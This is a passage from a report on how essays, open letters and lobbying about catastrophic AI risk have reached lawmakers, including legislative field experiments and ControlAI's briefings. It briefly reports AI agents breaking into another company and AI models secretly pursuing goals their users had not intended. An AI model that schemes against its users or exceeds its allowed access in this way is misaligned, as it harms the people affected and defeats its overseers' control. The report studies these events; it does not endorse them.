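A year later, on 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported. The book had proposed a similar remedy, but so had an open letter published a month after it, and the bill also followed six weeks of news about OpenAI's agents breaking into another company, Hugging Face. Sanders has distrusted large companies throughout his career and may have needed little persuading.

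### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that the AI industry should slow down and proposed a three-part plan that began with giving outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said they agreed with him.

Two members of Congress responded to Amodei by name on the day his essay appeared, according to ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna complained that Amodei had not called for a ban on AI that improves itself, and demanded criminal penalties for companies. Representative Ted Lieu thanked Amodei for his leadership and asked him to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models. In July, Lieu had introduced a bill to require this, so he was using the essay to promote an existing proposal.

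The next day other Democrats cited the warnings as a reason to act. Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (2026) quotes Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania as saying that the industry leaders' comments should be "a bright flashing red light" to the president and Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said Congress should slow AI down "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". Senator Ruben Gallego compared the companies to Dr Frankenstein asking for help with his monster. All three noted that the warnings came from the industry itself, and none mentioned outside evaluators.

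Republican leaders took the opposite position. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China. On 14 September President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress the following day, and the House soon left to campaign for the midterm elections. Amodei appealed to the federal government again later in the year, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

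The essay's effect is hard to judge because Congress was already busy with AI. Members had introduced or announced at least four bills on advanced AI between July and 9 September. On 11 September, the day before the essay, a group of House Democrats had written to Johnson asking him to keep the House in session until it passed AI safeguards. An Anthropic researcher had also just resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. The essay clearly led politicians to take public positions, but most of these look like positions they would have taken anyway.

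### Open letters

Unlike an essay, an open letter gets most of its influence from the people who sign it. The clearest example is the statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. In 22 words, it says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no reasons, so if it changed any official's mind, that must have been mostly because of who signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

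Governments' response to this sentence is better documented than their response to any of the essays. Sunak said the day after publication that the government was looking at it very carefully. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament. In October, shortly before hosting the first international summit on AI safety, Sunak read the whole sentence aloud in a speech (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023), but added that people need not lose sleep over the risk yet. A critic at spiked (2023) also repeated its phrasing, mocking Sunak for warning of existential threats "on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war".

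Two people told TIME that Sunak asked the three company heads at their Downing Street meeting why they had signed such a worrying declaration. But Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023), a Reuters report, dates that meeting to 24 May, six days before the declaration came out. Sunak may have seen an advance copy, since the organisers collected signatures before publication, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. The public speeches are therefore safer evidence than this account.

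The summit had other causes besides the signatures. When members of Parliament asked Clifford about its background, he said that 18 months of extraordinary investment in AI had drawn the interest of the public and policymakers, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead on something. The statement gave him a sentence he could quote without judging the technical arguments himself.

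The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published a more demanding letter two months earlier, on 22 March 2023. The institute asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to intervene if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no laboratory paused training or was ordered to by a government.

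The letter got one clear official response. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published their own letter. They said they agreed with the original letter's central concern but not with its more alarmist statements, and asked von der Leyen and President Biden to call a global summit. They used the original letter to support something they could do, but ignored its main demand.

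Organisers therefore face a trade-off, because a weaker text attracts signatories whom officials find harder to dismiss but leaves officials to decide what to do. The heads of the three leading laboratories did not sign the request for a pause, but did sign the sentence about extinction, which asked nothing specific of them. Sunak chose a summit and voluntary testing, far less than a pause. In Kingdon's terms, the statement strengthened the problem stream without adding to the policy stream.

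In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and the organisers also recruited Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden; and Prince Harry. Their signatures showed politicians that the cause was not confined to one party. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign.

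The bill that Sanders and Casar announced 11 months later has the same aim as the statement, but it proposes a permanent ban, while the statement set out conditions for lifting one. If the bill had included those conditions, that would be strong evidence of influence. The statement may plausibly have made the idea more respectable, but that is almost impossible to test. Bannon, who signed the statement, later acted in line with it. In September 2026 he told a conference in Washington that people had to "rise above it", and AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* noted how far his views on AI overlapped with those of Sanders.

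Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack and two House bills on advanced AI, which came the same month. Amodei then gave his essay nearly the same title. A politician who called for a slower pace that September could have been responding to the letter, the essay or neither.

### What separated the cases

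The table sorts the six essays and books by the furthest result for which there is public evidence.

| Text | Furthest result | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's essay (April 2023) | The author gained a government post | His record as an investor and his contacts |
| Yudkowsky's article (March 2023) | Awareness, briefly, at a press briefing | None needed, since Doocy quoted it |
| "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) | Unclear | Existing rivalry with China |
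| "AI 2027" (April 2025) | Awareness, by the vice president | None for the reading, but Vance was already interested in technology |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) | Unclear | The October 2025 statement and the Hugging Face attack |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) | Position-taking, for and against | Recent incidents and a resignation |

Hogarth and Yudkowsky published about two weeks apart, and both warned that a race to build superhuman AI could end in human extinction. The UK government hired Hogarth, while the White House press secretary laughed at a quotation from Yudkowsky. Their arguments alone explain little of this difference. Hogarth was an investor whom ministers could appoint without embarrassment, and he wanted to slow the race, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to end it, by force if necessary. Two cases in two countries prove nothing, but they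 are what one would expect if officials first consider who is speaking and whether they could act on the request.

"AI 2027" is the best evidence that argument, or at least good writing, can reach governments. The vice president read it even though Kokotajlo had no company, public office or large following. Presenting the forecast as a story may have helped, though nobody has tested that on policymakers.

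Timing helped too. The two letters of 2023, Yudkowsky's article and Hogarth's essay all appeared within ten weeks, between 22 March and 30 May. ChatGPT was a few months old, GPT-4 had come out on 14 March, and officials wanted someone to explain what was happening. Yudkowsky had been making much the same argument for years, but nobody had brought it up at a White House briefing before.

Private contacts are the hardest factor to judge because they leave little evidence. In Britain, people with direct access to Sunak designed the taskforce and obtained the companies' promises. The published texts may have mattered there mainly because those people could cite them.

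Several politicians also cited China as a reason for not acting. Vance and Johnson both did so when asked to slow AI down, and the commission that echoed Aschenbrenner wanted to go faster. Schiff found the same pattern in earlier federal documents, where competition absorbed other concerns about AI. An author who wants American officials to accept a slowdown probably needs to address China early in the article and show how each country could check that the other was complying.

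### How many articles left no trace

These cases are famous because something happened afterwards. People who study only the successes conclude that success is common, which is survivorship bias. A fair estimate of the odds has to count all the serious articles, including those that nobody in government ever mentioned.

Nobody has published such a count, but a rough estimate can start from a guess that 10 to 30 serious articles and essays on catastrophic AI risk appeared in English each month. That guess is probably low, since the Cato Institute's scholars alone were publishing more op-eds than that each month in 2015, though on all subjects. The period from March 2023 to September 2026 is 43 months.

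10 × 43 = 430 articles, and 30 × 43 = 1,290 articles

If all six texts in the table count as successes, the success rate is between 0.5 and 1.4 per cent. Only Yudkowsky's article, "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay produced a public response that clearly refers to the text. Counting those three alone gives a rate between 0.2 and 0.7 per cent. This count must miss some cases, but even if there were 15, five times as many, the rate would be between 1.2 and 3.5 per cent, and at least 96 in 100 serious articles would have left no public trace in government.

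Most people who write about AI risk have worse odds, because one of the three successes came from the head of a leading AI company and another from one of the best-known writers on the subject.

But an article can influence policymakers without the public knowing. Congressional staff rarely announce what they read. The public knows that Vance read "AI 2027" only because Douthat, who had just spoken to its main author, asked him about AI in an interview. If Douthat had asked only about immigration, the scenario would appear in this list as a failure, even though Vance had read it. The visible response to Yudkowsky's article also depended on one reporter's choice of question. The estimate therefore measures how often outsiders can see an effect, and the true rate of influence could be several times higher. It could also be lower, since some of the visible responses changed nothing.

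A researcher could get better evidence by choosing articles at random on the day they are published and following each for several years, as Baumgartner, Berry and their co-authors did with lobbying issues. Interviews with staff would reveal some of the private reading. Until someone does this, authors can take a famous success as evidence that influence is possible, but not as a guide to how likely it is.

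### Are company leaders' warnings promotion?

Amodei and the other company heads profit from AI, so many people suspect their motives. Some critics say the warnings serve as advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Others say that talk of distant dangers suits the industry. AlgorithmWatch, a European civil-society group, says it takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that the movements most concerned with them receive outsized resources because they "align well with Silicon Valley's technological ambition". A third objection is that companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

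The best reply is that many of the people giving these warnings have nothing to sell, and some have given up a job or risked money to speak. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep his shares. Hogarth sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining the government, and The New York Times reported that the company's value had since risen from about $4 billion to a possible $900 billion. Amodei himself co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

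The objections also conflict with each other. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but if regulation would ruin the companies, asking for it is an odd way to promote them. David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed donors instead of companies. He accused the charitable funder Open Philanthropy of paying for a global campaign about "Godlike" AI, as Fortune (2025) reported, and pointed out that 83 per cent of people in a Chinese poll thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The funder replied that it supports nonpartisan work on both the risks and the benefits. The poll is poor evidence for his charge, because China and the United States differ in many other ways. And if warnings do turn the public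 against AI, they don't help companies sell it.

Amodei's proposals may still be self-interested. One idea before Congress that September was to waive antitrust law so that AI companies could work together on safety, but the waiver could also let today's leaders agree to slow down while they are ahead. Policymakers can take a company's warning seriously without accepting its preferred remedy, and can consider what the company would give up under that remedy. Letting in outside evaluators who can publish what they find is risky for a company with something to hide. A company gives up almost nothing by saying in general terms that AI is dangerous, and officials should give that statement less weight from someone who sells AI than from someone who has given up money to make it.

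## Field experiments on contacting legislators

Advocates who contact legislators directly don't have to rely on them coming across an article. The effect of direct contact is also easier to measure, because a lobbyist can contact a random selection of legislators and compare them with the rest. Political scientists have run several experiments of this kind, mostly in US state legislatures. One was about AI but did not test warnings of catastrophe.

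### Emails about AI to every state legislature

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran that experiment in late 2021 (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). They and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering every state legislator in the country. Each office received one of six versions at random, all inviting the legislator to a webinar about AI. Two versions told a story, such as the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Two offered expert information and a fact sheet. The two control versions gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each type, one version stressed economic and geopolitical competition and the other stressed ethics.

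The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control emails, and a story raised it by 34 per cent. (In a later article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff put the figure for stories at 30 per cent.) The researchers concluded that stories worked as well as expert information. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well among legislators of both parties.

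These figures are relative increases, not the share of legislators who responded, so their practical importance depends on the base rate, the share of offices that would have responded to the control email. If that were, hypothetically, 3 per cent, a 34 per cent increase would bring it to about 4 per cent, or one more office for every 100 emails. If it were 15 per cent, the same increase would bring it to about 20 per cent, or five more offices for every 100 emails.

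Also, a click shows only that someone, possibly a junior staff member, was curious enough to look. None of these outcomes measures whether the legislator later raised AI in a committee or took a side on it.

The experiment also took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most legislators had heard much less about AI than they have now. Its stories were about things that had already happened or were under way, whereas a story about human extinction has to be a forecast, which an office could more easily dismiss as science fiction. Ethical concerns did as well as economic ones, which is mildly encouraging for people who worry about AI risk, but wrongful arrest is so different from extinction that there's no strong reason to expect the same response to both.

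Research on other subjects makes the case for stories less clear, because a story may get a legislator's attention but reduce their support. In trials described in Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, legislators' offices clicked on a fact sheet about substance use more often when the sender told a story about themselves. When the sender told someone else's story, offices opened the email and clicked on the fact sheet less often. In *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested messages about childcare on state legislators and found that stories could reduce their support for the policy.

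Schiff and Schiff also found that well-resourced legislatures with full-time staff engaged more than those that meet for about a month a year. Legislators engaged more in states that had not yet passed any AI laws. Emails may therefore be most useful when a subject is new and someone in the office has time to read them.

### A briefing from an advocate or a member of staff

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether information from lobbyists changes legislators' public positions. The researchers ran four experiments in two state legislatures between March 2016 and March 2018. They did not name the states, partly to protect the three lobbyists who worked with them.

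One of the experiments used in-person meetings with legislators about 16 bills to help veterans. It included 81 of the 99 members of the lower house in a Republican-controlled southern state. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had been an intern in the legislature, raised money for veterans and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. Unlike professional lobbyists, he was unpaid, but he was much better connected than an ordinary constituent. A staffer at the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans, offered the same information to other legislators. Each legislator was randomly assigned to meet the lobbyist, the staffer or neither, and the four bills each meeting would cover were also chosen at random.

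The researchers then looked at every combination of a legislator and a bill. Legislators cosponsored 16.3 per cent of the bills for which they were assigned no briefing, 13.5 per cent of those for which they were assigned a briefing from the advocate, and 26.7 per cent of those for which they were assigned one from the staffer. The advocate reported meeting 22 of his 24 assigned legislators, and the staffer 25 of 29. The staffer seems to have raised support by more than ten percentage points, while the advocate seems not to have raised it.

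Most of the staffer's advantage arose because, by chance, two bills that legislators liked anyway had gone disproportionately to the staffer. Someone who gives most of their briefings on a popular bill will look persuasive even if they change no one's mind. To correct for this, the researchers compared briefed and unbriefed legislators on the same bill, then combined the comparisons across all 16 bills. The staffer's estimated effect fell to 4.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval about −2 to 10), and the advocate's was −1.2 points (about −5 to 3).

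Camp and colleagues conclude that the information influenced legislators when it came from the staffer but not when it came from the advocate. The experiment alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the staffer's adjusted effect could easily be zero and the intervals for the two effects overlap a good deal. The researchers based their conclusion partly on an earlier experiment, in which a staffer's briefings had a clearer effect.

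### The earlier experiment with staff briefings

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes that experiment, which took place in the same legislature the year before. The staffer arranged private meetings with 76 legislators and briefed each on four bills chosen at random from 16 veterans' bills. The staffer explained what problem each bill addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law, and told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed it. All 76 agreed to a meeting, and 74 had one in person within three weeks.

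Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills that the staffer had explained to them and 8.1 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimated that a briefing raised the chance of cosponsorship by 5.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4), or about one extra cosponsor for every 20 briefings.

He also checked whether the briefings had merely made legislators aware that a bill existed. If so, they should have had little effect on bills that reached a floor vote, because by then every legislator would have heard of them. But the effect was nearly the same for bills that reached the floor (5.8 points) as for those that didn't (5.2). The briefings therefore seem to have given legislators information they could use, and in this case we can distinguish being aware of a bill from taking a position on it.

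One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, and the staffer pointed it out. Legislators who heard about the error were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by then. Zelizer picked out this bill after seeing what had happened to it, so this is weaker evidence than the main result. It does suggest that legislators were listening to what the staffer said and not just returning a favour for the visit.

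The conditions were unusually good for a briefing because legislators had lost their usual source of information on veterans and nobody had replaced it. The legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans, after which the median member of the lower house cosponsored 4.7 per cent of veterans' bills, down from 12.5 per cent. The state's 579 registered lobbyists worked for 737 groups, none of which represented veterans. A briefing probably adds less on a subject that many organisations already lobby about.

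Even then, the briefings worked mainly on legislators who often cosponsored the same bills as the sponsor, and had little effect on those who seldom agreed with the sponsor. Research on lobbying often finds this pattern. An advocate with time for 20 meetings might therefore gain more cosponsors by meeting likely supporters than by trying to convert opponents.

Combining the staffer's results from both years gives an effect of about 4.8 points. This is about 6 points better than the advocate's result (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 1 to 11). The calculation is rough because it assumes that the two years were comparable, but it supports the claim about messengers more strongly than the later experiment alone.

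The comparison still involves only two messengers, one staffer and one advocate. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer said he had held the briefings himself on behalf of the caucus. Camp and colleagues write that the same staffer took part the following year, which suggests that Zelizer was the messenger then too. Legislators may have trusted him because he worked for a nonpartisan caucus, but he may also have been better at explaining bills than the advocate. Researchers would need several staffers and several advocates to separate these explanations.

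### Emailed research and the trouble with counting tweets

Camp and colleagues ran their other three experiments in a northern state whose legislature pays high salaries and sits all year. In 2016 and again in 2017, a lobbyist for a private college asked roughly 200 legislators to tweet their support for student aid and college building grants in the state budget. He also sent each of them a one-page research report on one of the two, chosen at random. The report on building grants said, for example, that the state had funded only half of the previous year's applications.

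The reports produced no detectable increase in tweets. In 2016 legislators tweeted support in 3 of 210 cases where they had received the report and 6 of 210 where they had not. In 2017 the figures were 5 and 7 out of 206. The following year, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed 96 legislators about student aid and did not email 100 others. Nobody in either group tweeted about it.

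It is hard to learn much from differences between such small numbers, but the experiments make a large effect unlikely. The confidence intervals extend only about 1 point above zero for 2016 and about 2 points for 2017. A second year of lobbying did not seem to help either, though that comparison is based on only nine tweets.

The 2016 and 2017 experiments also tested something narrower than lobbying. Every legislator received the request to tweet, so the results measure the effect of adding a research report but not the effect of the request itself. *Informational Lobbying*, a review of the research, uses a definition of lobbying that an unsolicited email barely meets, "the transfer of information in private meetings and venues".

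The researchers measured support by tweets because legislators can't cosponsor or vote on individual items in this state's budget. They had some reason to think tweets were meaningful, since most state legislators use Twitter and often discuss policy there, and the college's lobbyist said he would consider such tweets a big win. But a legislator can support a request without announcing it. One replied to the lobbyist, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair". Talking privately to the chair of the relevant committee may help a college more than many tweets would, yet the experiment would have recorded it as a failure unless the legislator also tweeted.

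Advocates for AI safety can overestimate their influence when they count public statements as their main result, because legislators can easily sign a statement or post a message of concern and then do nothing.

### A meeting over a meal

In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) had more success with social media posts. They worked with a lobbying firm in California, whose legislature has 120 members. The firm asked a random third of the legislators, or their staff, for a meeting in the office and another third for a meeting in a local restaurant. It did not contact the rest. In both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked them to support a state policy and post about it on social media.

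Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want* reports that legislators lobbied in a restaurant publicly supported the policy over 25 percentage points more often than those who were lobbied in the office or had no meeting. Camp and colleagues, describing the same experiment, give an increase of 12 points. The larger figure may count only the people who went to the restaurant, and the smaller one everyone the firm had meant to invite. In either case, an office meeting seems to have had no more effect than no meeting.

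Each group had only about 40 legislators, so an increase of 12 points is about five people and 25 points is about ten. The result is worth taking seriously, but the size of the effect is uncertain. One of the researchers is a partner in a lobbying firm, so she had an interest in showing that lobbying works, although random assignment limits how much this could have affected the result.

The researchers suggest that people have more time and are in a better mood away from the office, and that accepting an invitation shows commitment on both sides. They did not test these explanations separately. The meals worked least well on legislators whose ideology was far from the interest group's, much as Zelizer's briefings did.

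### Phone calls and access to senior staff

Other experiments have varied who contacts the legislator. According to Camp and colleagues, Yan (2020) found that a call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) also found that calls from constituents increased support. Legislators have a reason to treat the two differently, since constituents can vote them out.

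Legislators also want campaign donations. Ordinary records make it hard to tell whether donations buy access, because people tend to donate to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians prefer to meet people who agree with them. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with the help of CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group. The group wanted a ban on a chemical and asked 191 offices in the US House of Representatives to meet with its local members. All the prospective visitors had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only a random selection of the offices this. It told the others only that the visitors were constituents.

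According to a summary by Kalla and Broockman, 19 per cent of the groups met a senior official when the invitation mentioned donations, compared with 5 per cent when it did not. The visitors were not famous or especially rich, and they had not necessarily given to the member of Congress they wanted to see. An office might have hoped for a future donation, or feared that the visitors would give to an opponent. The researchers acknowledge that it might also have taken the mention of donations as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

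Kalla and Broockman's experiment provides evidence about access but not persuasion, because they measured who came to the meeting and not what happened to the bill. In most offices, neither approach secured a meeting with a senior official. If an AI safety group had volunteers across the country, most of them would probably meet junior staff. That may not matter much if the junior staffer is the one who covers technology.

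### Research for mayors who could use it

The largest effect on an actual policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs after seeing them. In another, telling randomly selected mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes raised the share of municipalities that sent such letters by 10 percentage points.

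A mayor can send tax reminder letters without persuading a legislature, the letters are cheap, and hardly anyone objects to collecting taxes that people already owe. In Kingdon's terms, the researchers offered mayors a ready solution to a problem they already had. Someone who tells a legislator about catastrophic AI risk usually presents a problem the legislator didn't know about and a solution that would need a majority, a new agency and perhaps a treaty. The Brazilian result shows that politicians will act on research, but an effect anywhere near 10 points is unlikely for a law on superintelligence.

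### Lobbying outside experiments

Researchers can test the effect of a meeting or an email with an experiment, but to study a campaign by dozens of organisations over several years, they have to rely on observational comparisons of issues or bills. Baumgartner, Berry and their co-authors followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak relationship between how much money a side had and whether it got what it wanted. One reason is that rich organisations often had poor ones as allies. Another is that existing policy already reflects what powerful groups won in the past, so a wealthy group may only need to prevent change. Opponents who want to change the policy have to win at every stage of the process, so the group can stop them by winning at any one stage.

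Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, studied lobbying in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which record the positions that organisations take on each bill. Lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when organisations lobbied against them. It strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, but did not seem to win votes in committee.

The same pattern could arise if organisations prefer to spend their time on bills that already look likely to move, so it doesn't prove that lobbying puts bills on the agenda. The result for opponents is harder to explain this way, because opponents have most reason to fight bills that are likely to pass, yet the bills they fought did worse. If Butler and Miller are right, experiments that count cosponsors or tweets measure the wrong outcomes for detecting lobbyists' influence.

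### Why the results differ

The table sets the experiments side by side. Effects are in percentage points unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Messenger and method | Sample | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | AI think tank, by email | Over 7,300 state offices | Clicks and webinar attendance | 28% relative increase for expert information, 34% for stories |
| Zelizer | Caucus staffer, in person | 76 state legislators, 16 bills | Cosponsorship | 5.0 |
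| Camp and colleagues | Caucus staffer, in person | 29 legislators assigned, 25 met, 16 bills | Cosponsorship | 4.0, could be zero |
| Camp and colleagues | Citizen advocate, in person | 24 legislators assigned, 22 met, 16 bills | Cosponsorship | -1.2, could be zero |
| Camp and colleagues | College lobbyists, by email | 196 to 210 state legislators a year | Tweets | None detected |
| Grose and colleagues | Professional lobbyist, in a restaurant | All California legislators | Public support | 12, or over 25 |
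| Yan | Interest group, by phone | State legislators | Support for a bill | None detected |
| Kalla and Broockman | Campaign group, requesting meetings | 191 congressional offices | Meeting a senior official | About 14 for donors |
| Hjort and colleagues | Researchers, informing mayors | 2,150 municipalities across the experiments | Adopting a policy | 10 |

The order of the effects in the last column is weak evidence for choosing one method, such as taking legislators to lunch, over another. The outcomes range from a click to a working policy, and the easier ones should change more.

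The results vary partly because of who contacted the legislators. The advocate and the caucus staffer gave them the same facts about the same kinds of bill, but only the staffer seems to have made a difference. Legislators know that a lobbyist wants something, so they have reason to suspect that the lobbyist has left out inconvenient facts. The staffer told them about a drafting error in one of the bills, which a lobbyist for that bill would have been tempted to omit.

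Research on the public supports this. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, describes an online experiment by Adam Berinsky on a false rumour that President Obama's health care law would create "death panels". Support for the law was about 51 per cent among people who had not seen the rumour and 42 per cent among those who had. It recovered to 48 per cent when a Republican corrected the rumour, but fell to 37 per cent when a Democrat did. The Republican had no party interest in defending the law, which may have made the correction more believable. Legislators are not ordinary members of the public, but they probably also give more weight to people who speak against their own side.

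New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) suggests that the most influential people for bringing research to policymakers may be those who already work in government, because they have regular access to policymakers and established relationships with them. It notes that legislators with a scientific education are often trusted sources for their colleagues. Zelizer's other experiments support this. Signals from close colleagues affected which bills legislators supported and made briefings more effective. When a caucus discussed bills as a group, support increased most among members outside the sponsor's party.

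Because its lobbyist isn't a neutral member of staff, an organisation concerned about AI risk can offer its research to committee staff, a legislature's research office or a legislator with a technical background, and let them explain it to others. Nobody has tested whether information is as effective when legislators know that the staffer got it from an advocacy group. It might be less effective, but hiding the source would be dishonest.

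The effect of lobbying also depends on whether legislators already have a position. Zelizer's briefings had the most effect on legislators who often cosponsored the same bills as the sponsor, and the Californian meals had the most effect on those whose earlier positions were close to the interest group's. Lobbyists had little chance of persuading opponents or people who had already decided. Veterans' bills have few outright opponents, so many legislators were probably still open to persuasion.

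Third, researchers measured different outcomes. Emails can get people to click a link, but in Camp and colleagues' experiments, emailing a research report was not enough to get legislators to tweet. Donor status helps get a senior person to attend a meeting. Cosponsorship increased only after meetings, and only with one kind of messenger. These results fit quite well with the idea that each further step requires more trust, but no experiment has followed the same legislators through all the steps.

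Campaign groups seldom have evidence like this. ControlAI, a non-profit that briefs lawmakers on AI risk, reports how many of the lawmakers it meets go on to support its campaign, but it has no randomly chosen comparison group.

### Bills under way and unfamiliar risks

Most of these experiments began after someone had drafted a bill and found a sponsor, and in Camp and colleagues' northern state the items were heading for a vote. The remaining question was whether another legislator would add their name or say something in public. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can help to write a bill, get it onto the agenda or persuade the few people who decide whether it advances.

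The experiments also left out many legislative leaders. The college's lobbyist needed to speak to all the party leaders, so he would not let chance decide which of them he contacted. The trade association experiment excluded leaders and holders of important committee posts, and Zelizer excluded party leaders. These were sensible decisions for people with real bills to pass, but the experiments therefore mostly measured the response of ordinary members. If lobbying works by persuading a committee chair to hold a hearing, as Butler and Miller's results suggest it might, these experiments might find no effect even when lobbying was working well.

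Nearly all the work on a new risk happens at this early stage. An advocate who first told a legislator about superintelligence in 2022 had no bill to offer and didn't have to overcome a party line. The useful result would have been a question at a hearing or a staff member assigned to find out more. The null results on tweets and cosponsorship are very weak evidence about whether a briefing could have achieved that.

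Legislators who are unfamiliar with an issue may be easier to persuade because they have no fixed view, and the higher engagement with emails in states that had no AI laws is some evidence for this. But unfamiliarity could also make persuasion harder. The staffer's briefings on veterans relied on facts that were easy to check, such as the annual cost of a scholarship. A briefing on human extinction can't rely on such facts, and experts disagree about the basic claim. A legislator who doesn't know whom to believe may decide to wait. The messenger probably matters even more in that situation, because the legislator has little else to judge by.

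AI is also a less new political issue than it was in 2021. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) observes that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, and studies how such issues come to divide the parties. By September 2026, leading Democrats and Republicans in Washington had taken opposite sides on whether to slow AI down. An experiment with legislators who had barely thought about AI in 2021 may be a poor guide to members of Congress who now have a public position to defend, though it may still be a reasonable guide to state legislators who have heard about chatbots and jobs but never about loss of control.

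Researchers could test AI-risk briefings by offering them to randomly selected state legislators, with advocates briefing some and legislative staff briefing others, and checking a year later who had asked for a hearing, assigned staff or sponsored a bill. Congress is too small for this to work well. If a briefing raised cosponsorship of a single bill from 8 to 13 per cent, roughly what Zelizer found, an experiment that briefed half of the 535 members and compared them with the rest would detect the effect slightly less than half the time. There are more than 7,300 state legislators, so researchers would have a good chance of detecting it even if they briefed only one in ten.

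## AI-risk briefings and the industry lobbying they compete with

Nobody has yet run such an experiment, so the evidence on AI-risk briefings comes mostly from the people who give them. One of the most detailed accounts is García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 British politicians for ControlAI. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

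### How ControlAI briefs a politician

García Martínez started by looking for politicians who were already interested in AI, which was slow. She then wrote to others who had shown no interest, and more of them agreed to meet than she expected. If someone didn't answer, she wrote again, because she thought a reply depended mostly on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry with her for this, and some thanked her.

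A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attend. García Martínez starts by showing politicians the 2023 expert statement on extinction and explaining who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, because a politician has little reason to take a campaigner's word that AI could cause human extinction. Some politicians read down the list of signatories and remark on names they recognise, such as Bill Gates. If a politician objects that company bosses are exaggerating to attract investment, she points to the scientists who signed and to employees who were willing to give up shares to speak out.

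She then explains that the concern arises because engineers train AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and so don't fully understand how the systems work. As evidence, she uses a short video by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The video describes experiments in which models schemed, meaning they secretly pursued goals their users had not intended. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before the public uses them.

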